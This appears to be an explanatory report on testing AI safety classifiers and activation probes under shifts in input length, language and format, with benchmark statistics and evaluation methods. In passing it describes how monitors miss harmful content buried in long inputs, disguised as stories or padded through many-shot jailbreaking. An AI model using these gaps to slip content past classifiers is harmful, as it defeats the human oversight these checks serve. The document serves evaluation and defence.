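# Testing safety classifiers on longer inputs, other languages and other formats

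## What safety classifiers do and what distribution shift means

A safety classifier labels text as harmful or harmless. The text may be what a person sends to an AI model or what the model writes back. Companies add these classifiers to chatbots and other products built on large language models, and use the labels to block a request, cut off a reply or pass a case to a human reviewer. The underlying model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts still get past that training, so developers add a separate check. The operator's policy defines what counts as harmful, and most policies include violence, self-harm, sexual content and help with crimes.

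Developers test these classifiers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of texts, each with a correct label. Most benchmark texts are short English prompts. In use, the same classifier also processes long documents, text in many languages, conversations with many turns, and logs of AI agents that browse the web or run code. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a classifier's training or test data and the inputs it receives in use. After a shift, a good benchmark score may be a poor guide to how the classifier performs.

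### From text to verdict

A classifier can check either the user's input to the model or the model's output. These tasks call for different judgements. In *Llama Guard*, which introduced Meta's classifier of that name, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from a zoo. The question is harmless, but the answer falls under criminal planning. Llama Guard uses one model for both tasks, changing only the wording of the instructions to specify whether it should assess the user's messages or the assistant's.

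Suppose the zoo reply goes through such a classifier. The software first wraps the conversation in a template that states the task, lists the forbidden categories and fixes the format of the answer. The classifier, itself a language model, then computes a number called a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Only two of these matter here, the logit for "unsafe" and the logit for "safe". Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, convert the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

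score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

where u is the logit for "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe". The score depends only on the margin u − s. If u is 3 and s is 2, the margin is 1 and the score is 0.73. The last step compares the score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 the system flags the reply; at 0.8 it lets the reply through. A model that simply prints the likelier of the two words is working at 0.5, whether or not anyone chose that number.

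The choice of threshold depends partly on which mistakes the operator most wants to avoid. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, picked the value that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, and gave false alarms on everyday traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. *PGuard* (2026) uses a separate threshold for each category of harm, and in one version the thresholds for model replies range from 10% to 99%.

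Replies also reach the user a few words at a time, so a check that runs only at the end is too late to keep the user from seeing harmful text. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) reran a small classifier after every sentence and stopped the reply once the score reached the threshold. This cut off 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

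### Guard models, prompted classifiers and activation probes

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to work as a safety classifier. Llama Guard, for instance, is a fine-tuned version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. A guard model reads text, usually the policy together with the conversation, and answers with a word. Anyone who can see the probability of the answer's first word can use it as a score and set a threshold. *TWGuard* (2026) does this with "safe" and "unsafe", and Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) with "Yes" and "No". Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also has a coarser control. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third verdict, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

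The recovered score is sometimes of little use. Some guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict, and by then the probabilities are almost all close to zero or one. Na found that 99.8% of one such model's scores were at zero or one, so moving the threshold would change very few verdicts. A guard model may also fail to produce a verdict. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested WildGuard, a 2024 guard model, on inputs of 32,768 words, and 39.7% of its replies were invalid output, meaning that the researchers' software could not read them as a verdict.

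A prompted classifier is a general language model that classifies text from instructions alone, without special training for the job. Kramár and colleagues appended each user request to a fixed detection prompt, sent the result to Google's Gemini models and parsed the reply. This gave them a verdict but no score on which to set a threshold, a limit that comes more from their set-up than from the method. The ShieldGemma Team used GPT-4 in the same role and recovered a score from the log-probability of its first token. Whether an operator can do the same depends on the company that serves the model, and *CorrectGuard* (2026) notes that standard interfaces generally do not expose probabilities for arbitrary candidate answers. Without those probabilities, an operator can adjust the classifier only by rewording its instructions.

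OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between these two kinds. It is a guard model because it is fine-tuned, but OpenAI trained it to apply whatever policy the operator supplies at run time. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical Report* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform the model, and that the time and compute it needs make it hard to run on all of a platform's content.

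An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a monitored model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes for every token, rather than the text itself. It takes the activations from one layer and turns them into a score. How it merges thousands of token scores into one matters a great deal for long inputs. The score is continuous, so the threshold can be adjusted. Because the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues built matched Gemini-based prompted classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) stresses that a probe fits the internal geometry of a single version of a model, and that routine changes such as further fine-tuning or compression can change the activations it reads even when the text stays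 the same.

### Measuring a classifier

Imagine a test set of 1,000 texts, 400 of them harmful, and a classifier that flags 330.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 (true positives, TP) | 100 (false negatives, FN) | 400 |
| Harmless | 30 (false positives, FP) | 570 (true negatives, TN) | 600 |

Four common metrics follow from these counts.

| Metric | Formula | Value here |
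|---|---|---|
| Harmful recall: share of harmful texts that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 300 / 400 = 75.0% |
| False-positive rate: share of harmless texts that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 30 / 600 = 5.0% |
| Precision: share of flagged texts that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 300 / 330 = 90.9% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 600 / 730 = 82.2% |

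F1 is the main metric in much of the guard-model literature. It is low whenever precision or recall is low, and it does not depend on true negatives.

All four change when the threshold moves. AUC does not. The letters stand for the area under a curve that plots harmful recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area has a simple meaning. It is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful text outscores a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half:

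AUC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ P(harmful score = harmless score)

If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The harmful text scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A test set that contains only one class has no such pairs, so its AUC is undefined.

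AUC gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. An operator who blocks one harmless request in ten will soon lose users, so Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured recall at the threshold where the false-positive rate is at most 1%. They compared a fine-tuned safety classifier with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy, the share of all texts labelled correctly, but lowered its recall at the 1% limit from 40.0% to 13.8%, because reasoning raised the classifier's confidence to near-certainty in wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

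### Three ways the data can shift

If X is a text and Y is its correct label, a benchmark is a sample from one joint distribution P(X, Y) and live traffic is a sample from another. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any difference between two such distributions. This definition is very broad, and statisticians have names for the more specific cases.

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the rule that links text to label does not. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes this as a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Longer text is one example. When Chen and colleagues placed short labelled passages inside harmless Wikipedia text, Llama Guard 3's recall on harmful inputs fell from 66.1% at 256 words to 14.5% at 32,768. The test assumes that a harmful passage makes the whole input harmful however much text surrounds it, which seems a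 fair reading of most policies.

Prevalence, the share of inputs that are harmful, can also change. In prior probability shift, P(Y) changes while the distribution of texts within the harmful and harmless classes stays the same. For example, one benchmark might be 40% harmful and another 10%. A classifier's precision falls as prevalence falls, so it is usually lower still on live traffic, where a far smaller share of requests is harmful.

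The rule that determines the correct label can also change, which the literature calls concept shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a lender that revises its loan policy, so that an applicant with the same finances gets a different answer. Ding and colleagues tested safety classifiers under this kind of change. Their annotators sorted 2,000 prompts into five tiers of severity, and the researchers then drew the line between harmless and harmful in three places. The prompts stayed the same, and the model wasn't told which rule applied. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 82.6% under the strictest rule, 71.4% under the middle one and 54.8% under the loosest. In loose mode, its F1 rose from 58.0% to 66.7% as the rule loosened.

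So a drop in a test score does not reveal its own cause. Take the classifier from the table of counts and change one thing at a time:

| What changes | Harmful recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 5.0% | 90.9% | 82.2% |
| Inputs get longer, and the classifier catches only 222 of the 400 harmful texts | 55.5% | 5.0% | 88.1% | 68.1% |
| The test set has 100 harmful and 900 harmless texts | 75.0% | 5.0% | 62.5% | 68.2% |
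| A looser rule makes 128 of the 400 harmful texts harmless; the classifier flags 96 of those | 75.0% | 17.3% | 61.8% | 67.8% |

F1 is about 68% in all three cases, but only the longer inputs have made the classifier worse at finding harmful text. With fewer harmful texts in the set, it still flags the same share of harmful texts and the same share of harmless ones. With the looser rule, it returns the same 1,000 verdicts, but some of the correct labels have changed.

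Recall and the false-positive rate together separate the cases in this table because each row changes only one thing. Real comparisons can change several things at once. When Ding and colleagues loosened their rule, the harmful share of the prompts fell from 50% to 37.5% and then to 25%, so Qwen3Guard's decline reflects both the new rule and the new prevalence. A single change can also meet the definitions of both covariate shift and prior probability shift, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out. If a chatbot becomes popular with people who ask about hacking, and questions about hacking are harmful more often than other questions, the mix of topics and the prevalence both change.

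Comparisons between benchmarks are especially easy to misread, because each benchmark has its own texts, its own share of unsafe texts and its own rule for what counts as unsafe. The largest Qwen3Guard appears to fail badly on new data in one mode and to improve in the other. In strict mode, its F1 is 91.4% on a benchmark called Aegis and 68.9% on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts to a chatbot. In loose mode, the figures are 76.0% and 82.8%.

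A shift can also make the threshold wrong while leaving the ranking of texts intact. If every score falls, harmful texts may still score higher than harmless ones even though most of them are now below the threshold. *CorrectGuard* found something close to this in models that predict whether a safety classifier's verdict is right. On datasets outside their training, AUC stayed high, but even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 points on average. Guard models may have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classify well on held-out benchmarks but attach unreliable probabilities to their verdicts. This kind of error is fairly easy to fix with some labelled examples from the new setting. When Ding and colleagues retuned Qwen3Guard's threshold for their loosest rule, its F1 rose from 54.8% to 67.1%.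 Changing the threshold doesn't help if the classifier can no longer distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones.

### Ordinary shift and deliberate evasion

These shifts can happen without anyone intending them. The inputs change when someone pastes in a long contract or a company launches its product in a new country. This report covers such ordinary shifts, not deliberate evasion, in which a person chooses wording because the classifier misses it.

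Under ordinary distribution shift, the inputs do not depend on the classifier, so a representative sample of them gives a usable estimate of its error rate. But an attacker who fails can rewrite the request and try again, so an error rate measured on one set of attacks may not apply to many others.

A remedy for one may not work for the other, either. Kramár and colleagues tested both on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected was trained without very long prompts, yet it missed only 3.0% of the harmful requests that they buried in long stretches of computer code. It missed 42.5% when Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised such requests as part of a story. Attackers can also exploit length. Chen and colleagues cite many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with examples that make a model less likely to refuse. The Wikipedia articles in their own test were not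 designed as an attack, but the guard models still missed most of the harmful passages.

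## The lengths, languages and formats that public benchmarks contain

Chen and colleagues took the passages for their length test from 17 public benchmarks, including many of those researchers usually use to compare guard models. Their appendix gives the size, label balance and average length of each. It also covers two newer sets of replies from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table below lists the prompt sets and then the reply sets, with each group ordered from shortest to longest. For reply sets, the last column gives the average length of the user's prompt, followed by the average length of the reply.

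| Benchmark | Text to classify | Items | Harmful | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Prompt | 446 | 44.2% | 8.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Prompt | 100 | 100% | 11.4 |
| JailbreakBench | Prompt | 200 | 50.0% | 12.9 |
| OR-Bench | Prompt | 1,974 | 33.2% | 17.0 |
| StrongREJECT | Prompt | 313 | 100% | 25.9 |
| ToxicChat | Prompt | 5,083 | 7.1% | 28.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompt | 1,964 | 53.9% | 44.9 |
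| HarmBench | Prompt | 320 | 100% | 64.8 |
| WildGuardTest | Prompt | 1,699 | 44.4% | 75.4 |
| SALAD-Bench | Prompt | 26,318 | 100% | 94.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompt | 1,680 | 31.1% | 111.0 |
| AIR-Bench | Prompt | 5,694 | 100% | 120.6 |
| WildJailbreak | Prompt | 2,210 | 90.5% | 120.6 |
| Aegis | Prompt | 1,199 | 53.0% | 130.9 |
| S-Eval | Prompt | 110,000 | 100% | 182.1 |
| BeaverTails | Reply | 3,021 | 57.4% | 13.1 + 59.8 |
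| SafeRLHF | Reply | 16,422 | 52.3% | 22.2 + 86.1 |
| JailbreakBench | Reply | 300 | 36.7% | 79.7 + 99.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Reply | 813 | 48.5% | 12.9 + 115.7 |
| XSTest | Reply | 446 | 17.5% | 8.4 + 139.4 |
| HarmBench | Reply | 602 | 45.4% | 160.2 + 218.1 |
| WildGuardTest | Reply | 1,709 | 16.6% | 75.1 + 272.0 |
| Qwen3GuardTest | Reply | 1,059 | 53.7% | 13.2 + 681.0 |
| ReasoningShieldTest | Reply | 2,200 | 28.6% (15.2% ambiguous) | 83.5 + 809.6 |

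### Short texts and uneven labels

Ranked by average prompt length, the middle of the 15 prompt sets is HarmBench, at 65 words. The longest, S-Eval, averages 182 words, well under a printed page. Replies are longer, but only the two sets with replies from reasoning models average more than 300 words.

These lengths are means, so a benchmark with a low mean can still contain a few very long texts, but the mean limits how many. ToxicChat's prompts average 28.2 words, so at most 2.8% of them (28.2 / 1,000), or 143 prompts, can have 1,000 words or more. The real number is lower, because reaching that limit would require every other prompt to be empty.

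The share of harmful items ranges from 7% to 100% across the benchmarks. Among the prompt sets, ToxicChat has the lowest share. It consists of real messages that people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. When researchers write or generate the items themselves, they decide how many are harmful.

Six of the prompt sets contain only harmful prompts: SimpleSafetyTests, StrongREJECT, HarmBench, SALAD-Bench, AIR-Bench and S-Eval. Together they hold about 90% of the prompts in the table, because S-Eval is so large. These sets can measure recall on harmful prompts but not false alarms, so a classifier that flagged every input would get a perfect score.

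Results in *AprielGuard* (2025), the paper that introduced ServiceNow's guard model of that name, show that benchmarks containing only harmful prompts can favor a model that raises more false alarms. The three-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 caught all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and 98% of those in HarmBench, both harmful-only sets, while ShieldGemma caught 76% and 84%. On ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless, ShieldGemma did better, with an F1 of 67% to Granite Guardian's 45%. Across all the harmful-content sets in the paper, Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 21% of harmless items and ShieldGemma 7%.

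Researchers can add harmless texts from another source, but then the label may correlate with the source. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 classifiers on 79,331 texts from four datasets. All 35,938 harmless texts came from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, a large collection of naturally occurring text with automatic toxicity scores, so the false-positive rates describe only one kind of writing. Harsh and colleagues list this as a possible bias, but report that the models ranked consistently when they analysed RealToxicityPrompts on its own.

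The share of texts labelled harmful in that study also depends on a cut-off. RealToxicityPrompts gives each text a toxicity score, and Harsh and colleagues counted a text as harmful if it scored above 0.5. In their benchmark, 90.6% of texts would count as harmful with a cut-off of 0.3, but only 24.5% with a cut-off of 0.7. F1 changes with the labelling rule, as it did in the tests by Ding and colleagues. Qwen3Guard's F1 is 81.9% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 49.4% with a cut-off of 0.7.

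Long harmless text is also scarce in these benchmarks. All the harmless prompts in the table come from nine sets, none of which averages more than 131 words per prompt. An operator can therefore learn almost nothing from these sets about how often a guard model will wrongly flag a contract or a medical report.

### Mostly single prompts

*AprielGuard* also gives the format of each of the 21 public sets in its evaluation. Some sets contain harmful content, and the others contain attacks, meaning jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions).

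| Type of set | Standalone prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 7 sets, 9,555 items | 4 sets, 35,144 items |
| Attacks | 8 sets, 14,164 items | 2 sets, 3,909 items |

Many items are listed as conversations, but most of these consist of one question and one answer. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, which supply 30,065 of the items, are collections of question-and-answer pairs, and XSTest's replies are single answers to single prompts. The two attack sets in that column, from WildGuard and WildJailbreak, have 1,699 and 2,210 items, and Chen and colleagues list sets of the same sizes as prompts.

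Neither group includes a public set of long documents or agent logs. The ServiceNow team had to build its own test sets for both.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to widen the range of formats with *GUARDSET-X*. They collected more than 150 safety policies from eight fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule. A second round of prompting produced harmless texts on the same topics, which makes them harder than usual to classify. The researchers recast both kinds as statements, as questions or instructions, and as conversations in which the user's intent emerges gradually. The dataset has more than 100,000 items.

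Kang and colleagues compared classifiers' scores on conversations and single messages in two fields, after dropping five classifiers that scored very poorly. Of the remaining 14, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations than on single messages for code generation, and 13 did for cybersecurity. Kang and colleagues credit the extra context, which is plausible, but the conversations also contain the AI model's replies, so a classifier may simply have more harmful text to find. Language models wrote these conversations to illustrate a rule, and such tidy examples may be easier to judge than a real chat that wanders between topics. GuardSet-X also has no long documents or agent logs, and most of its policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

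### The same sets in one comparison after another

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with results on two public classification sets, ToxicChat and the moderation set it published in 2022. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis in partnership with Nvidia, uses ToxicChat, WildGuardTest and XSTest. The table shows how often the same benchmarks are used and how many items each version contains.

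| Test set | OpenAI | *AprielGuard* | Harsh and colleagues | Artificial Analysis | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Used | 4,975 | – | 5,083 | 5,083 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Used | 1,670 | – | – | 1,680 |
| WildGuardTest (prompts) | – | 1,699 | – | 1,699 | 1,699 |
| XSTest (prompts) | – | 450 | – | 450 | 446 |
| HarmBench (prompts) | – | 299 | 103 | – | 320 |
| StrongREJECT | – | – | 154 | – | 313 |
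| BeaverTails | – | 13,799 | 11,553 | – | 3,021 |

So when several comparisons agree that a guard model is good, they may all rest on the same evidence. Larger collections don't necessarily help. GuardBench, from 2024, combines 40 datasets, but Kang and colleagues point out that it inherits the weaknesses of those datasets. Chen and colleagues built even their 32,768-word inputs around passages from one of these benchmarks.

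The Artificial Analysis suite makes a careful but narrow comparison of specialist guard models, a moderation service and prompted classifiers. It measures speed as well as accuracy, but it tests only prompts and leaves the slot for the assistant's reply empty. Its 7,232 prompts average about 38 words each, based on figures from Chen and colleagues. Artificial Analysis names multi-turn conversations and tool calls as the next things to test.

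Papers reuse the same benchmarks but run them differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Harsh and colleagues kept only 103 of HarmBench's 400 items, because they left out copyright, cybercrime and misinformation. Papers also give models different instructions. On ToxicChat, OpenAI reports an F1 of 79.9% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, while *AprielGuard* reports 70% for the same model. OpenAI used a short prompt adapted from its internal policies, and the ServiceNow team behind *AprielGuard* wrote a policy from its own list of harms. They also used slightly different selections of items, which may have contributed to the gap. That gap of about ten points is larger than many of the differences between rival models.

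### How long real inputs are

Long inputs cost more to process, so the best data on real inputs come from engineers who study how to run language models cheaply. *Denoising Surface* (2026) gives prompt lengths for two collections of chatbot conversations from around 2023: LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a public website for trying out models, and ShareGPT, conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6.12 billion requests made to a commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026. For *TraceLab* (2026), Zhu, Jacob and colleagues logged their own use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, from September 2025 to June 2026.

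All of them count tokens. In English, four tokens make roughly three words.

| Source | What counts as one input | Median tokens | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A prompt | 42 | 100 |
| ShareGPT | A prompt | 42 | 208 |
| Nixon and colleagues | A whole request, including any earlier turns | Thousands, in every month | About 5,850 |
| Zhu and colleagues | One step of a coding agent | About 119,000 of history and 875 of new text | About 154,000 |

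Typical prompts in the two chat collections are about as long as those in the benchmarks. A median of 42 tokens is about 30 words, close to ToxicChat's average. The means are several times higher than the medians because a minority of prompts are very long.

How long can be estimated. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, studied 1.48 billion requests to a marketplace for AI models and found that input lengths roughly follow a log-normal curve, meaning that the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. On such a curve the mean and the median determine everything else:

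mean / median = exp(σ² / 2)

If prompt lengths in LMSYS-Chat-1M follow a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation of their logarithm (σ) is about 1.3. One prompt in ten would then exceed roughly 230 tokens, and one in a hundred would exceed roughly 900. By this estimate, the benchmarks' prompts are only a little shorter than those a public chatbot received in 2023.

Public benchmark inputs are much further in length from those on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, which range from about 100 tokens to about 100,000, with some beyond that. The middle of that range is higher than in the chat collections, partly because each new turn resends the earlier conversation, along with the operator's instructions and any attached documents. Nixon and colleagues also found that people who joined the platform later typically sent longer inputs than those who joined early. Similarly,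 Zhang and colleagues found that very long inputs were more common on their marketplace than in BurstGPT, an earlier public trace.

Coding agents read even longer inputs, with about 119,000 tokens of history at the median step. The longest inputs in Chen and colleagues' main test are 32,768 words, or roughly 44,000 tokens, which is little more than a third of that. AprielGuard's training data stop at 32,000 tokens. Half of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected had 25 tool calls or fewer, but one in ten had at least 176 and one in a hundred had at least 1,438.

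These figures overstate the problem for an operator who sends the classifier only the newest text, which in the coding sessions would be 875 tokens at the median step. But the classifier then can't use the earlier context, and a command that looks harmless may be harmful given what the user asked for earlier. How far real inputs differ from the benchmarks therefore depends on how much context the operator sends, which comparisons of guard models rarely discuss.

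Each source also leaves out many people. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers visitors to one website and ShareGPT covers people willing to publish their chats, so private and commercial uses are largely absent. The platform in *A Year in LLM Serving* hosts models such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi, so it misses people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through those companies' own apps. The paper also counts requests rather than people, so one automated program can outweigh thousands of individuals. Zhu and colleagues' data come from 43 developers, who were using the agents for their own research.

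The mix of tasks also varies. When Zhang and colleagues sorted 100,000 requests by topic, nearly half were about science, mathematics or engineering, and programming was a small category. A platform popular with programmers would have quite a different mix. The topic labels are least reliable for long inputs, because the tool that labelled the training examples read only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt.

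The public versions of all three recent traces contain token counts and times but no text, which protects users' privacy. As a result, nobody can use them to learn whether harmful requests tend to be longer than harmless ones, or where in a long input the harmful part usually appears. ToxicChat has real prompts with harm labels, but they are short and come from one chatbot demo.

### Languages

Qwen3Guard supports up to 119 languages and dialects, but the public sets offer few ways to check such a claim. In *AprielGuard*'s collection of harmful-content sets, only Aya Redteaming covers several languages. It has harmful prompts in eight languages and, like the harmful-only sets above, no harmless ones. The ServiceNow team used 987 of its items, some of which may be in English, and these make up 2.2% of the collection. The team calls the shortage of good multilingual benchmarks a major limitation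 of the field. To compensate, it machine-translated its English sets into eight languages and regional varieties.

The other comparisons provide less evidence about performance across languages. Harsh and colleagues tested only English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on translated exam questions that the model answered as a chatbot. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. This suggests that it understands Yoruba much less well, but OpenAI notes that the test does not directly measure how well the model classifies content.

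The most useful figures on real traffic come from *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. English made up 82.9% of all tokens, by the detected language of the prompt, and Simplified Chinese nearly 5%. Russian and Spanish were prominent among the rest. Spanish is the only one of these languages into which the ServiceNow team translated its sets.

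About 17% of tokens were therefore in languages other than English, several times the share in the benchmarks. The figure is probably higher for the general public, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, as *State of AI* notes, and people who use a chatbot on their phone in Hindi or Arabic are unlikely to go through it. The share of tokens also differs from the share of people or conversations, because a single coding agent working in English can use more tokens in an afternoon than a casual user does in a year.

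## Why a random test split overstates accuracy on new sources

An operator whose traffic differs from the public benchmarks needs to know how a classifier performs on text from a new source. The usual test instead measures performance on sources the classifier was trained on. Developers pool several labelled datasets, shuffle the examples and set some aside for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the pool into five parts and train five classifiers, each on four parts, then test each on the remaining part. Each test example is new to the classifier, but the training data include many other texts from the same dataset, often with the same template and similar length and style.

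### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Suppose all the harmless examples are emails from the energy company Enron, and all the harmful ones are role-play prompts from WildJailbreak. A classifier that flags anything not laid out as an email will score almost perfectly on a random test split, but it will miss every harmful email and flag every harmless story.

This shortcut pays best when each dataset is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, as many public sets are, because anything that identifies the dataset then gives away the label. Mixed datasets weaken the shortcut without removing it. If dataset i supplies n_i of the N examples, and a share p_i of them is harmful, a classifier that knows only the source can always pick that source's commoner label:

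accuracy from the source alone = Σ (n_i / N) × max(p_i, 1 − p_i)

For the 105,000 texts in *When Benchmarks Lie* by Fomin (2026), this comes to about 90%. Always answering "harmless" would be right only 53% of the time.

Neural networks can easily learn to recognise an example's source. In 2011 the computer-vision researchers Torralba and Efros trained a model to identify which dataset an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the experiment with three large and varied image collections. A modern network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with about 33% for guessing.

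In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained activation probes, each on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy on held-back examples from the same pair of datasets was above 98%. But probes trained on one of two sets of harmful questions caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, depending on the model and the training set. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases also had high accuracy on the same-source tests, above 95% in most cases.

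To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the test prompts but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%, so the probes had evidently learned how the harmful datasets phrase a request. They had also learned alarming words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as one about killing a Python process. Training on a single harmful source makes such shortcuts especially easy to learn, so a probe with more varied training data would probably do better.

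Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that the label can be predicted from the words alone in many public safety datasets, and that on some a probe scores almost perfectly after only 32 labelled examples. They built new datasets from minimal pairs, two texts that share every word except the ones that decide the label. In one pair, a user asks which home printer can produce passable twenty-pound notes, and in the other text the notes are stage money. Format, length and source are then nearly the same for both labels, so a classifier can't use them to tell harmful from harmless.

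Test examples that closely resemble each other also inflate scores. About a quarter of the standard test split in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection, comes from templates. One fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 99.7% on those examples and 98.3% on the ones from real sources. That gap means several times as many errors on real text, and it was wider for simpler detectors.

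### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Hate speech researchers met this problem before today's safety classifiers existed. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reviews studies that trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. In one comparison of four datasets, F1 fell by 2 to 30 points, and in another study it fell by more than 30.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing applies the same idea to a large pool. The tester trains on every dataset except one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this until each dataset has had its turn. For K datasets D₁ to D_K, Fomin writes the result for dataset i as

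LODO_i = Metric(f trained on all datasets except D_i, tested on D_i)

where f is the classifier and the metric can be accuracy, recall or anything else that the labels in D_i allow.

Fomin collected 18 public datasets. Across them, 47% of the examples were harmful, counting jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information as well as plainly harmful requests. One very small dataset used the same system prompt as a larger one, so Fomin merged the two, leaving 17 to hold out. The classifiers were activation probes, built for four models. Each probe applied logistic regression, a standard linear method, to the model's activations at the last token of the user's message.

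| Monitored model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the gap that Fomin reports.)

An AUC of 0.996 means that a harmless text outscores a harmful one in about one pair in 250. At 0.912, this happens in about one pair in 11. Some of the drop may arise because Fomin pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But pooling can't explain all of it, because AUC ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655 within individual mixed datasets, where one probe gives all the scores.

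Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allow a direct comparison on Llama-3.1-8B between training with a source and training without it.

| Dataset | Harmful | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed prompt attacks) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
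| Qualifire (mixed prompt attacks) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (company emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (mixed prompt attacks) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed prompt attacks) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Small differences between the two accuracy columns mean little, because the columns use different samples from each dataset and Deepset's test split has only 116 texts. The large differences do matter. The false-positive rate on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron was left out of training. One plausible reason is that most of the remaining training emails contain attacks. Across five datasets that mix harmful and harmless texts, the weighted average gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy was still 12.5 points, so single-label datasets can't be the only cause of the gaps.

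A probe's detection rate on one new source is a poor guide to its rate on the next. When Fomin held out each dataset, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist mostly of direct harmful requests. The rate depends just as much on which model is monitored. With InjecAgent held out, the probe caught 98.9% of its prompt injections on Llama-3.1-8B and none of them on Qwen-3.5-2B.

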